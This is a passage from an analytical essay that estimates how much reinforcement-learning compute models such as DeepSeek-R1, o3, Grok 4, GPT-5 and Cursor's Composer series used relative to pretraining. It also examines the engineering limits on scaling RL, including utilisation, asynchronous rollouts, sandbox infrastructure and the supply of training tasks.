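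Erdil's token count is also inconsistent with the training settings. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or 512 rollouts. DeepSeek limited each rollout to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and to 65,536 for the remaining 2,200. If every rollout had reached its limit, R1-Zero would have generated about 0.21 trillion tokens. R1 trained on the same number of chips for about 80 hours, compared with 198 for R1-Zero, so at the same pace it would have added less than 0.1 trillion. Together they would total about 0.3 trillion, roughly a seventh of what Erdil assumed.

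At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, 0.3 trillion tokens would take only about 9 × 10²² FLOP. This rule leaves out the compute for attention, which becomes considerable in very long rollouts. But many rollouts must have ended well before the limit, so 1.6 × 10²³ is more likely too high than too low.

Chip hours are enough to calculate the RL ratio. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI research assistants, quotes DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million H800-hours for the full training of DeepSeek-V3. R1's 147,000 hours are 5.3% of that, rather than Erdil's 20%. The 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 would have needed about 57 days to reach that total, while R1-Zero and R1 together used 512 chips for less than 12 days.

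Even 5.3% overstates the compute used to train R1, because it includes R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained R1 in a separate sequence of fine-tuning and RL stages, which took 41,000 hours, or 1.5% of the hours used for DeepSeek-V3. But the total leaves out preliminary experiments, which DeepSeek ran on a smaller model and older chips.

### From Llama-Nemotron to DeepSeek-V3.2

Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, from spring 2025, used almost the same chip time for RL as DeepSeek had. Its RL ratio was only 0.4%, because its base Llama model had taken 13 times as much pretraining compute as DeepSeek-V3. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, also from spring 2025, had a ratio below 0.01%.

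xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July 2025 with a chart on which RL used about as much compute as pretraining. That was ten months after o1-preview. A launch chart is not a precise measurement, and if it compares chip time rather than FLOP, the RL stage probably performed fewer operations than pretraining. Even so, xAI was claiming a ratio about 19 times as high as R1's.

OpenAI released GPT-5 a month later. Epoch AI estimates that its RL stage used 10% to 200% as much compute as pretraining. If GPT-5 has the same base model as GPT-4o, as SemiAnalysis claims, its pretraining took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Combining the two ranges would give between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP for RL.

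*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's December report on a successor to V3 and R1, puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the pretraining cost, and later gives the same figure for the RL budget. Ten percent of the original 2.788 million GPU hours for DeepSeek-V3 would be about 279,000 hours, nearly twice the total for R1.

Compared with the published hours for R1, "more than 10%" means that DeepSeek roughly doubled its RL ratio in eleven months, and possibly more than doubled it, since 10% is a lower bound. The same figure would have looked like no progress if Erdil's estimate of 20% for R1 had been right. DeepSeek also named too little post-training compute as one of three reasons why openly available models were falling behind those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and it expected more RL to improve reasoning further.

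### Cursor's Composer models

Composer is Cursor's series of coding models. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) reported that the company had scaled RL 20-fold on the same pretrained model since Composer 1, a few months earlier. It also reported that post-training had used more compute than pretraining the base model.

Cursor's 20-fold increase in RL compute after Composer 1 is the clearest public case of a rapid increase after o3. The company and the base model stayed the same, and the increase was twice as large as OpenAI's from o1 to o3. If RL made up nearly all of the post-training, Composer 1 must have had an RL ratio of at least about 5%, similar to R1's. Cursor could then multiply its RL compute by 20 without much more than doubling the total training compute. Another company may have paid for most of the original total.

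The ratio can't be converted into FLOP, because Cursor didn't name the base model. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noticed the omission when Composer 1 came out. A Cursor researcher answered questions about it online by saying the company's main focus was RL.

Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 in March 2026 similarly didn't mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot employees found out by examining the model (The Decoder, *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source*, 2026). Lee Robinson of Cursor then wrote that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model had come from the base. The Decoder describes this as a quarter of the pretraining, but the post, which Digital Applied (2026) quotes, refers to all compute. Cursor had therefore used about three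 times as much compute as had gone into the base model.

According to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor's share of the total compute rose to 85% for Composer 2.5, built on the same base in May 2026. Cursor therefore used about 5.7 times the compute of the base, or 1.9 times what it used for Composer 2. Growing 1.9-fold in two months is equivalent to growing tenfold in about seven months, which is slower than the step to Composer 1.5 but much faster than the fourfold yearly growth of the largest training runs.

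Composer 2.5's training compute can be roughly converted into FLOP. According to BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, Cursor's chart attributes 7.5% of the compute to the earlier model Kimi K2 and another 7.5% to the additional training that turned it into K2.5. K2 was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters per token. If K2 used the same number, its pretraining took 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that is 7.5% of the total, the remaining 85%, Cursor's share, is about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

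That is 200 times the figure for R1 and about as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. The estimate relies on a secondary website's reading of a chart. It covers all of Cursor's training, so it is an upper limit on the RL compute.

The table gives the whole series. Percentages are relative to the pretraining of the base model.

| Date | Model | Amount | What it covers | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
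| September 2024 | o1 | A tenth of o3's | RL | Reading of OpenAI's chart |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 chip hours, 5.3% | RL and some fine-tuning, including R1-Zero | Developer's number |
| Spring 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 chip hours, 0.4% | RL | Developer's hours, outside conversion |
| April 2025 | o3 | 10 times o1's | RL | Reading of OpenAI's chart |
| Spring 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning | Under 0.01% | RL | Outside estimate from published settings |
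| July 2025 | Grok 4 | About 100% | RL | Reading of xAI's chart |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 to 200% | RL | Outside estimate |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% of cost | RL or all post-training | Developer's number |
| February 2026 | Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | All post-training | Developer's number |
| March 2026 | Composer 2 | About 300% | All of Cursor's training | Developer's number |
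| May 2026 | Composer 2.5 | About 570% | All of Cursor's training | Developer's number |

None of these figures covers GPT-6 Astra, Muse Spark, Kimi K3 or the Claude and Gemini models of 2026. The 2026 rows all come from one company that built on other developers' base models, so they are a poor guide to what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google did in the same months.

### Why the percentages do not line up

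Part of the table's rise from 5% to 570% is real, and part of it comes from developers counting different things.

The size of the base model explains some of the largest differences between the ratios, including the one between DeepSeek's and Nvidia's. Cursor's ratios are also higher because its base model, Kimi K2.5, took relatively little compute to train, about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, or perhaps a fifth of GPT-4o's. If Cursor had done the same training on top of GPT-4o, it would have used roughly 110% of the base model's compute instead of 570%.

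Post-training can include much more than RL, so its total compute can overstate the compute used for RL. The difference is small for R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. Three passes through them would take about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 2% of the total for R1. Composer 2 could have a much larger gap. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token in a large dataset consisting mostly of code. Cursor calls this continued pretraining, and it should count as pretraining when calculating an RL ratio.

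If half of Cursor's compute for Composer 2 went into continued pretraining, the ratio of RL to pretraining compute would be 60% instead of 300%. Taking the base model's compute as 1 unit, Cursor's training took 3 units, with 1.5 for pretraining and 1.5 for RL, which gives a ratio of 1.5 / 2.5. The same split for Composer 2.5 gives 74% instead of 570%. The true split could be quite different, but these figures don't establish that RL overtook pretraining at Cursor.

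Continued pretraining also makes the figure for DeepSeek-V3.2 less clear. Before post-training, DeepSeek trained the model on another 946 billion tokens to adapt it to a method that handles long texts with less compute. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, DeepSeek-V3 needed about 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens. At that rate, the adaptation would have taken about 170,000 H800-hours, more than R1 and R1-Zero took together.

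A ratio of chip hours or costs also differs from a ratio of FLOP, because RL usually does less arithmetic per chip hour. DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip hours and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP imply a utilisation of about 30%. Under the rule of 8 FLOP per parameter per token, R1-Zero's 101,000 hours and maximum of 0.21 trillion tokens imply at most about 17%. R1-Zero alone therefore used 3.6% as many chip hours as pretraining, but at most about 2% as many FLOP. Chip hours are more useful for estimating how many chips a company can move.

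Some models also benefit from RL that doesn't appear in their own totals. Llama-Nemotron Ultra learned from solutions written by R1, and Phi-4-reasoning from solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. In an extreme case, DeepSeek turned several existing models into reasoning models by fine-tuning them on R1's 800,000 examples, with no RL in this final training. For one of them, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, two or three passes through the examples would have taken about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, little more than 1% of what R1 and R1-Zero had used.

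DeepSeek did something similar with its own models for DeepSeek-V3.2. It used large-scale RL to train separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, programming and web search, then trained the final model on their output before applying RL to that model too. The figure of more than 10% could include the specialists' training or only the last stage. Outsiders can't tell from the finished model how many RL runs contributed to it.

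### Headroom at each date

By Erdil's estimate of R1's RL compute, RL could have grown fivefold before it matched the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V3, and about 170-fold before it reached 10²⁶ FLOP, the approximate size of the largest training runs in early 2025. If o1 used as much RL compute as R1, and o3 used ten times as much, o3's RL compute could still have grown about 17-fold before it reached the size of those runs.

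Using the published chip hours raises all three headroom estimates. R1's headroom rises to 19 relative to its own pretraining and to about 630 relative to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. o3's rises to 63 relative to a run of that size. Chip time gives the same ratio for R1, since a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 93 million H100-hours at 30% utilisation, 630 times as many as DeepSeek used.

o1 had more headroom to its own pretraining than R1, because GPT-4o's pretraining took between 1 and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, several times as much as DeepSeek-V3's. The next table uses this range for OpenAI's models. A value below 1 means that the figure for RL already exceeded the limit.

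| Date | Model | Compute assumed for RL, in FLOP | Headroom to its own pretraining | Headroom to a 10²⁶ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1, if equal to R1 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 63 to 310 | 630 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 19 | 630 |
| April 2025 | o3, at ten times o1 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 6 to 31 | 63 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | Equal to pretraining | 1 | 1 or less, if pretraining took 10²⁶ or more |
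| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | 0.5 to 10 | 1 to 100 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 3 × 10²³ | Under 10 | Under 330 |
| February 2026 | Composer 1.5 | More than pretraining | Under 1 | Unknown |
| May 2026 | Composer 2.5, all of Cursor's training | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 0.2 | 3 |

The headroom values for o1 and o3 are probably near the top of the plausible range. An RL stage of 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP would be 0.3 to 1.6% of GPT-4o's pretraining, while Epoch AI assumed 1 to 30% for OpenAI's reasoning models. If o3's RL took as much chip time as GPT-4's pretraining, as Redwood Research guessed, the largest run would be only about 10 times as large as o3's. A cautious estimate of the headroom for o3 is therefore a factor of 10 to 60.

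The correction to R1 changes the size of the overhang more than how long it should last. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, growing 630-fold takes only a little over two months longer than growing 170-fold.

Headroom varied greatly between companies in 2025. If its chart is right, xAI had none left relative to its own pretraining by summer, while DeepSeek still had a factor of up to 10 in December. DeepSeek's low ratio of RL to pretraining compute may reflect a shortage of chips, since it had far fewer than its American competitors and also needed them for experiments and other models. Doubts about RL are a less likely explanation, because the company wrote that it wanted to put more compute into it.

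The last column uses a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in every row, although the actual limit rises over time. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year from early 2025, they exceeded 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by May 2026, and Composer 2.5 had headroom of at least a factor of 12 instead of 3. Cursor announced in May that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. By the rough conversion above, that would be about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining and RL together.

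Ord's factor of a million might come from measuring growth from the earliest version of o1 on OpenAI's chart, a version OpenAI never released. If the finished o1 used 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP for RL, that early version used about 1.6 × 10²⁰. Grok 4's RL stage would have used 10²⁶ FLOP if its pretraining used that much, which is about 600,000 times the early version's RL compute. Measured from the finished o1, the increase would be about 600-fold.

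## Whether a cluster built for pretraining can run reinforcement learning

The argument for a sudden scale-up depends on a company being able to move chips from pretraining to RL. DeepSeek used H800s for both V3's pretraining and R1's RL, so the type of chip is no obstacle. But an RL step combines several kinds of work, and only the last resembles pretraining.

### One step, in order

In pretraining, the text already exists. In each step, every chip receives pieces of text of a fixed length, processes all the tokens in a piece in parallel, and exchanges gradients with the other chips. Each chip does the same amount of dense arithmetic per step.

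An RL step begins with copying the model's current weights to the chips that will generate rollouts. Some systems use the same chips for generation and training. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) explains that these systems must rearrange the weights between the two phases because the software for each phase spreads the model across chips differently.

Next, the generating chips produce the rollouts. In a coding task, one rollout is a whole working session. Fireworks AI handled rollout generation for Cursor's Composer 2. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks says that a session might have 50 turns, in which the model writes code, calls a tool and waits for the result. The tools run in a sandbox, an isolated simulated computer. When the session ends, a grader scores it. The training chips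 then process the scored rollouts much as they would pretraining text and compute the update, and the next step starts with the new weights.

Most environments run on servers with ordinary processors and no AI chips, according to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025). The *Composer 2 Technical Report* states that every sandbox was a small virtual machine that could run a browser, and that each of Cursor's sandbox clusters managed hundreds of thousands of them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a later DeepSeek model, says DeepSeek needs millions of sandboxes at once. DeepSeek raised the number that fit on one server from about 1,000 to more than 2,500, so a million sandboxes need about 400 servers. Those servers are a modest addition to a cluster with tens of thousands of AI chips, but pretraining doesn't need them, so a company has to set them up before it can move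 the chips to reinforcement learning.

Sandboxes and graders can keep the AI chips waiting. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) ran 960 rollouts at a time in one experiment, described in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, an issue of the SemiAnalysis newsletter. Some sandboxes failed to start and others took an hour, because the sandbox provider limited the experimenters' account. In *KLong* (2026), which trained a model on very long tasks, all the rollouts hit the same time limit together. The graders couldn't keep up, and the generating chips stood idle until the developers let them begin the next batch early. JetBrains ran its graders on a separate cluster, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), so that they never competed with the other work for chips or memory.

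### Why generation leaves arithmetic unused

A model generates one token at a time, and for every token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. An H100 can read about 3.3 trillion bytes and perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or roughly 300 operations per byte. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and needs about 2 FLOP per token, so a chip generating a single rollout performs about one operation per byte. It uses only about 1/300 of its arithmetic speed because it is limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read its memory.

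The usual remedy is to generate many rollouts together, because the chip can then read a parameter once and use it for all of them. In this simple calculation, 300 rollouts would keep the chip's arithmetic units fully busy. In practice, the chip must also read a stored record of earlier tokens for each rollout. These records fill up the memory and limit how many rollouts a chip can handle at once.

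Models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token need even more rollouts. Kimi K2.5, the base of Composer 2, uses only about 3%, so the chips would have to work on nearly 10,000 rollouts at once for the average parameter to serve 300 tokens each time it is read. RL batches typically contain only 256 to 1,024 rollouts, according to *BatchGen* (2026), a paper on generating text in bulk.

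### Waiting for the longest rollout

Rollouts also differ greatly in length. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the RL system of the Chinese company Meituan, where the longest 1% of rollouts were more than ten times as long as the median. In a synchronous system, which finishes each batch before it updates the model, chips sit idle until the last rollout is done. Adding chips barely helps, because the tokens of a rollout have to be generated one after another, at a speed limited by memory bandwidth.

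*BatchGen* found that the last eight or fewer rollouts of a batch, each longer than 40,000 tokens, took up 30 to 80% of the generation time, with at most one active rollout for every two chips. Generation took 60 to 80% of the total training time, so much of the cluster was idle for long periods.

A company could stop the long rollouts and train on the others, but Hu and colleagues argue that the long ones contain the most useful reasoning. A common compromise is to start more rollouts than the update needs and drop those still running when enough have finished. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues discarded 60% of the rollouts they started.

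### From FLOP to chip time

At low utilisation, the same amount of RL compute requires more chips or more time. When Denain and Wu estimated the cost of training runs, they assumed a utilisation of 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining. For RL, they assumed 0.05 to 0.20 in the text of their article but 0.01 to 0.10 in the appendix, and they don't explain the difference. Neither RL range is based on measurements.

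The conversion is

RL ratio in chip time = RL ratio in FLOP × pretraining utilisation / RL utilisation

At 25% utilization for pretraining and 5% for RL, each FLOP of RL takes five times as much chip time. A model with an RL ratio of 0.2 in FLOP has therefore used as many chip hours for RL as for pretraining. The table compares this example with the two sets of assumptions, using the geometric midpoint of each range.

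| RL utilisation | Pretraining utilisation | Chip time per FLOP of RL, relative to pretraining | RL ratio in FLOP at which chip time is equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (article's text) | 23% | 2.3 times | 0.44 |
| 5% (example) | 25% | 5 times | 0.20 |
| 3.2% (appendix) | 23% | 7.2 times | 0.14 |

R1-Zero's utilisation of at most 17% would be near the top of the range in the article's text, but a measurement from June 2026 fits the appendix better. Chen and colleagues trained a 235-billion-parameter model from Alibaba with 64 chips for training and 192 for generation, and the training chips reached 10.5% utilisation. Under the rule of 8 FLOP per parameter per token, generation adds a third to the useful work of training. The total is then 3.5% of the peak speed of all 256 chips, or 2.5% if the 10.5% leaves out time spent waiting. The experiment was small and used open-source software, and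 large AI companies probably do better.

The correction applies to headroom estimates based on counting tokens, but not to those based on R1's chip hours, which already include the time its chips wasted. If GPT-5's RL stage used 10% as many FLOP as its pretraining, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, it would have taken half as many chip hours as pretraining in the five-to-one example. OpenAI could then have scaled up its RL by a factor of two, rather than ten, before it matched pretraining in chip time.

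Utilisation can also improve. A company that raises it from 5% to 15% gets three times as much RL from the same chips. This is a one-time gain, but it can arrive much faster than new hardware.

### Training before all the rollouts are finished

Most of the improvement has come from asynchronous RL, in which generation and training run at the same time. Dzhulgakov estimates that a synchronous system leaves half of its capacity idle, because the training chips and the generating chips take turns working. In an asynchronous system, the training chips start on whichever rollouts are ready, and the generating chips receive new weights every few minutes without waiting for the slowest rollouts to finish.

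The drawback is that some rollouts are outdated when the model learns from them. If the weights are updated ten times during a rollout, training on it encourages or discourages choices that the current model might no longer make. A small delay does little harm, but a large one can make training unstable. *ReFlow* (2026) calls this the "staleness dilemma", because a system that allows only small delays still has to wait for long rollouts. The experiment with 64 training chips accepted rollouts up to 16 updates old.

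Developers handle unfinished rollouts differently. Cursor updates the weights on the generating chips in the middle of a rollout, so that later tokens come from a newer version of the model. Meituan keeps old versions of the model running on some of the chips until the rollouts that began with them are finished. Hu and colleagues report that this made generation up to 8.2 times as fast as in a synchronous system and the whole process up to 2.12 times as fast, with no loss in learning. The overall gain is smaller because generation is only part of each step. If generation takes 60% of the time, making it 8.2 times as fast makes the whole step 2.1 times as fast.

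At the end of 2025, DeepSeek still generated one large batch of rollouts and split it across several updates, so the later updates used slightly outdated rollouts. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a filter that drops a rollout if it scored below average and the current model would be much less likely to write it than the version that wrote it. Below-average rollouts that are still typical of the model stay in, because DeepSeek thinks a model learns most from its own mistakes.

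Even up-to-date rollouts can cause trouble, because the generation and training software round numbers slightly differently. In a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, this difference can send a token through different parameters in training than in generation. DeepSeek and Cursor record which parameters the model used during generation and make the training software use the same ones. DeepSeek found this crucial for stable training.

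By September 2026, DeepSeek used asynchronous generation for nearly all of its RL. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports a side effect: short rollouts finish first, so the early updates contain too many of them. DeepSeek discards some of these short rollouts and also ignores tokens that come from very old versions of the model. Adding new rollouts a whole batch at a time made the training metrics swing wildly, and after several attempts at scheduling, DeepSeek settled on replacing each rollout as it finished.

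Dzhulgakov thinks asynchronous RL loses perhaps a few percent in learning and gains far more in speed. His company sells this kind of service, but DeepSeek's and Meituan's adoption of the method supports his view. Asynchronous RL still leaves some waiting. *TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) shortened the steps of long-reasoning RL by another 21 to 22% by moving rollouts between chips and stopping some early.

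### Dividing the chips between generation and training

If generation and training run on separate chips, a company must divide them between the two. Generating a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on it, so Cassano concludes that, in theory, generation needs only a third as many chips as training. He calls it a "myth" that RL needs far more compute for generation, and blames inefficient open-source software. Published splits are very different from this ratio.

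| Run | Training chips | Generating chips | Share of time the training chips waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassano's theoretical split | 3 | 1 | None |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3 with very long rollouts | 48 | 24 | 30 to 60% |
| Chen and colleagues, GLM-5 | 128 | 128 | 74% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3 with partial rollouts | 32 | 64 | 60% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3 with long reasoning | 64 | 192 | 30% |
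| Beam | Up to 1,920 | Up to 8,576 | Not given |

Generation was the bottleneck in all four of the newsletter's experiments, even though it had three times as many chips as training. All four used open-source software, so Cassano may be right about the cause. But Beam's developers built their own asynchronous system, which they used to process over 80 million rollouts, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) still lists more than four generating chips for every training chip. The theoretical split assumes that generation uses a chip's arithmetic as efficiently as training does, which is hard to achieve when memory bandwidth is the limit.

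The best split also changes during a run. In the GLM-5 experiment, rollouts grew longer as the model went from 20 tool calls per rollout to 51. The tasks were also too easy. Every attempt succeeded on 55% of the problems, which left no failures to learn from, so the time spent generating those attempts was wasted. Some systems, including Mellum2's, still fix the split at the start, so it may be wrong by the end of the run.

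DeepSeek uses the same chips to generate rollouts and to update the model. Its software can interrupt generation after any token, run an update, and continue the rollouts where they stopped. The same mechanism lets DeepSeek pause RL when it needs the cluster for other work. Once a company has such software, it can switch chips to RL and back almost immediately. Building the software takes much longer, and most developers were still working on it in early 2025.

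### The time limit that more chips do not remove

Updates in an RL run are sequential because each one starts from the weights the last one produced. More chips allow more rollouts per update, which makes the update more reliable, but they don't shorten the longest rollout. If each update has to wait for a new set of two-hour rollouts, 1,000 updates take 2,000 hours, or about 83 days.

R1-Zero was far from this limit. Its 10,400 steps took about 69 seconds each. At two hours each, they would have taken 2.4 years. Composer 2's training steps took 5 to 15 minutes, so 1,000 of them would take 3.5 to 10 days. But tasks are getting longer. In one of the newsletter's experiments, the slowest rollout of a step ran for 7,500 seconds, a little over two hours. In June 2025, Patel and AJ wrote that tasks in which a model operates a computer often last several hours.

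Asynchronous RL relaxes the limit by overlapping the steps. If the system accepts rollouts that began up to K updates ago, the minimum time per step falls to the rollout's duration divided by K. With K = 16, two-hour rollouts allow a step every 7.5 minutes.

| Duration of the longest rollouts | 1,000 steps without overlap | 1,000 steps with rollouts up to 16 updates old |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 days | 10 hours |
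| 2 hours | 83 days | 5 days |
| 24 hours | 2.7 years | 63 days |

These are lower bounds, since they leave out the time for the updates. The limit is no longer serious for two-hour tasks, but it still is for tasks that take a model a full day, and a company with ten times as many chips would face the same 63-day minimum. It could accept even older rollouts or drop the slowest ones, but the model would learn somewhat less well.

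Another way to use more chips is to do several RL runs in parallel and combine the results. DeepSeek trains versions of its model with different tools and settings, merges their weights, and starts the next runs from the merged model. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it used more than 40 specialised models as teachers for the final one. DeepSeek reports further gains from merging. But ten parallel runs may not be as good as one run with ten times as many steps, because later steps in a single run can build on what the model learned in earlier ones.

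### Generating on chips in several places

RL needs less from a cluster's network than pretraining does. Pretraining chips exchange large amounts of data at every step, so they need very fast connections. In RL, a small group of chips can hold a full copy of the model and generate rollouts on its own. It receives new weights only every few minutes and sends back text and a little extra data. Only the chips that compute the updates need to be connected as closely as in pretraining.

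Cursor took advantage of this because large clusters were hard to find. It computed Composer 2's updates in one cluster and generated rollouts in others in the United States and Europe. Cassano counts four clusters in total, all far apart. The main difficulty was sending out the weights. A full copy of the model is about a terabyte, and sending one every ten minutes would require a constant 13 gigabits per second to each site. But each update changes few of the weights, so Cursor sent only the changes. Dzhulgakov puts these at about a twentieth of the full model, and the technical report puts them at "a handful of gigabytes", an even smaller figure. The transfer usually took less than a minute, and generation paused for about 30 seconds to load the new weights.

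Patel and AJ cited earlier evidence that RL could work this way. Prime Intellect had used RL to train INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model, on computers around the world. They also knew of at least one AI company that generated training data on chips that serve customers, which are partly idle outside the busiest hours. Cursor did the same for Composer 2, using chips that served its previous model when demand for that model was low. Dzhulgakov adds that generation can run on older chips or a mix of chip types.

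This could add a useful amount of compute without taking any away from customers. OpenAI used $1.8 billion worth of chip time for customers in 2024. If a quarter of that (an illustrative figure) had been available for RL, it would have added $450 million, nearly as much as OpenAI spent on all its final training runs that year. These chips could have handled the generation but not the updates. Generation is usually the bottleneck, though, so RL needs the extra chips most there.

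## What else had to grow: tasks, graders, experiments and safeguards

Chips that a company moves to RL are useful only if the company has suitable tasks for the model to attempt, graders that score the attempts correctly, and a training recipe that works at the larger scale. The argument for a sudden scale-up depended on none of these running short before the chips did. In 2025 people worried mostly about a shortage of tasks. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing more tasks than it could check, and that summer both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their RL for security reasons.

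### Tasks at the edge of the model's ability

RL usually compares several attempts at the same task, as with the eight rollouts on the divisors of 360. *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives the rule: take the score of a rollout and subtract the average score of its group. A positive result makes the choices in that rollout more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and a larger number means a stronger push. With scores of 1 or 0, the rule gives these values:

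| Correct rollouts out of eight | Average score | Value of each correct rollout | Value of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None correct | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 3 | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | None wrong |

When all eight succeed or all eight fail, every value is zero. The model learns nothing about which approach works, although generating the group took as many chips as usual. If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is

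1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

That is 99% for a task the model solves half the time, 57% for one it solves 10% or 90% of the time, and 15% for one it solves 2% of the time.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment companies for Epoch AI's newsletter. Several wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a 2% success rate, a group of 64 rollouts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success, so larger groups make hard tasks usable. But the developer still has to generate about 49 failures for every success.

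A larger RL run needs harder tasks as well as more of them, because tasks become less useful as the model learns to solve them. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, and keeping some that it can't solve yet because they become useful later in the run. As Cursor's Composer 2.5 improved during RL, it began to get most of its training problems right, so Cursor had to keep selecting and creating harder ones while the run continued.

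### Finding and generating tasks

Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but no comparable collection exists for RL, and SemiAnalysis wrote in January 2026 that developers had to build most tasks from scratch. A pessimist in 2025 could argue that this would stop RL long before developers ran out of chips. Tasks written by hand would be few, and nobody outside the AI companies knew what happened to a model that trained for too long on too few tasks. A company might have to end its RL early, unable to usefully spend even $100 million on it. Separately, Josh You of Epoch AI was very unsure how well RL would work in fields less clear-cut than mathematics and coding.

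The main reply is that software can produce tasks too. Programmers have left a huge record of problems and solutions on GitHub, a website where they store and discuss code. SemiAnalysis describes how SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks, uses this record. The process starts with 450,000 proposed code changes. It keeps a change only if at least one test fails before the change, all the failing tests pass after it, and nothing else breaks. A model writes the instructions for installing each program. After filtering, 21,336 tasks remain, less than 5% of the original number. DeepSeek built coding tasks similarly for DeepSeek-V3.2, starting with millions of reported problems and their fixes and ending with 24,667 tasks.

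A low yield matters little when the process is automatic, but the supply of old code changes is finite. SWE-smith, another project that SemiAnalysis describes, gets around this limit by having a model insert bugs into working programs. Cursor has an agent remove a feature from a program that comes with many tests. The task is to restore the feature, and the tests serve as the grader.

DeepSeek went further and generated whole environments. Its agent collected data on a subject such as travel, stored it in a database and wrote tools for searching it. The agent then wrote an easy task, a program to solve it and a program to check the solution, and made the task harder step by step. One finished task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that repeats no city, hotel or restaurant and stays within a budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding such a trip takes a long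 search, but a short program can check it. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks.

Those made up only about 5% of DeepSeek's 85,000 or so tasks for agents. The largest group, 50,275 tasks, consisted of questions that models had written for other models to answer with a real search engine. Together, these two groups, both written by software, made up nearly two thirds of the tasks.

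Synthetic tasks might be too easy, or might teach a model only how to solve synthetic tasks, and DeepSeek tested for both. In a sample of 50 fully synthetic tasks, an earlier version of its model solved 12% on the first attempt and GPT-5 solved 62%, so the tasks were hard enough. DeepSeek then ran RL on these tasks alone. The model improved considerably on three benchmarks of tool use, while a version that had done RL only on coding and search didn't. This is good evidence that synthetic tasks can teach something general, although DeepSeek ran the tests itself and all three benchmarks resemble the training tasks.

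Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, released two months earlier. Training compute rose only 1.9-fold, so tasks per unit of compute rose about 13-fold. In coding, at least, the supply of tasks could grow much faster than compute. But coding is the easiest field to create synthetic tasks in, and Cursor didn't publish how many tasks it used.

### What companies spend on environments

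Companies also buy tasks. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 firms founded to sell RL environments. A copy of a website for a model to practise on costs about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds. At that price, 300 would cost $6 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models. Copies of more complex products cost more. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of the messaging program Slack. Most single tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though in rare cases they reach $20,000.

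Barber and Denain compare the price of a task with the compute developers spend on it during RL, which Mechanize, a firm that sells coding environments, estimates at about $2,400. A task would then cost between 8% and 83% as much as the compute. A developer spending $1 billion on RL compute would need about 420,000 tasks, which would cost $83 million to $830 million.

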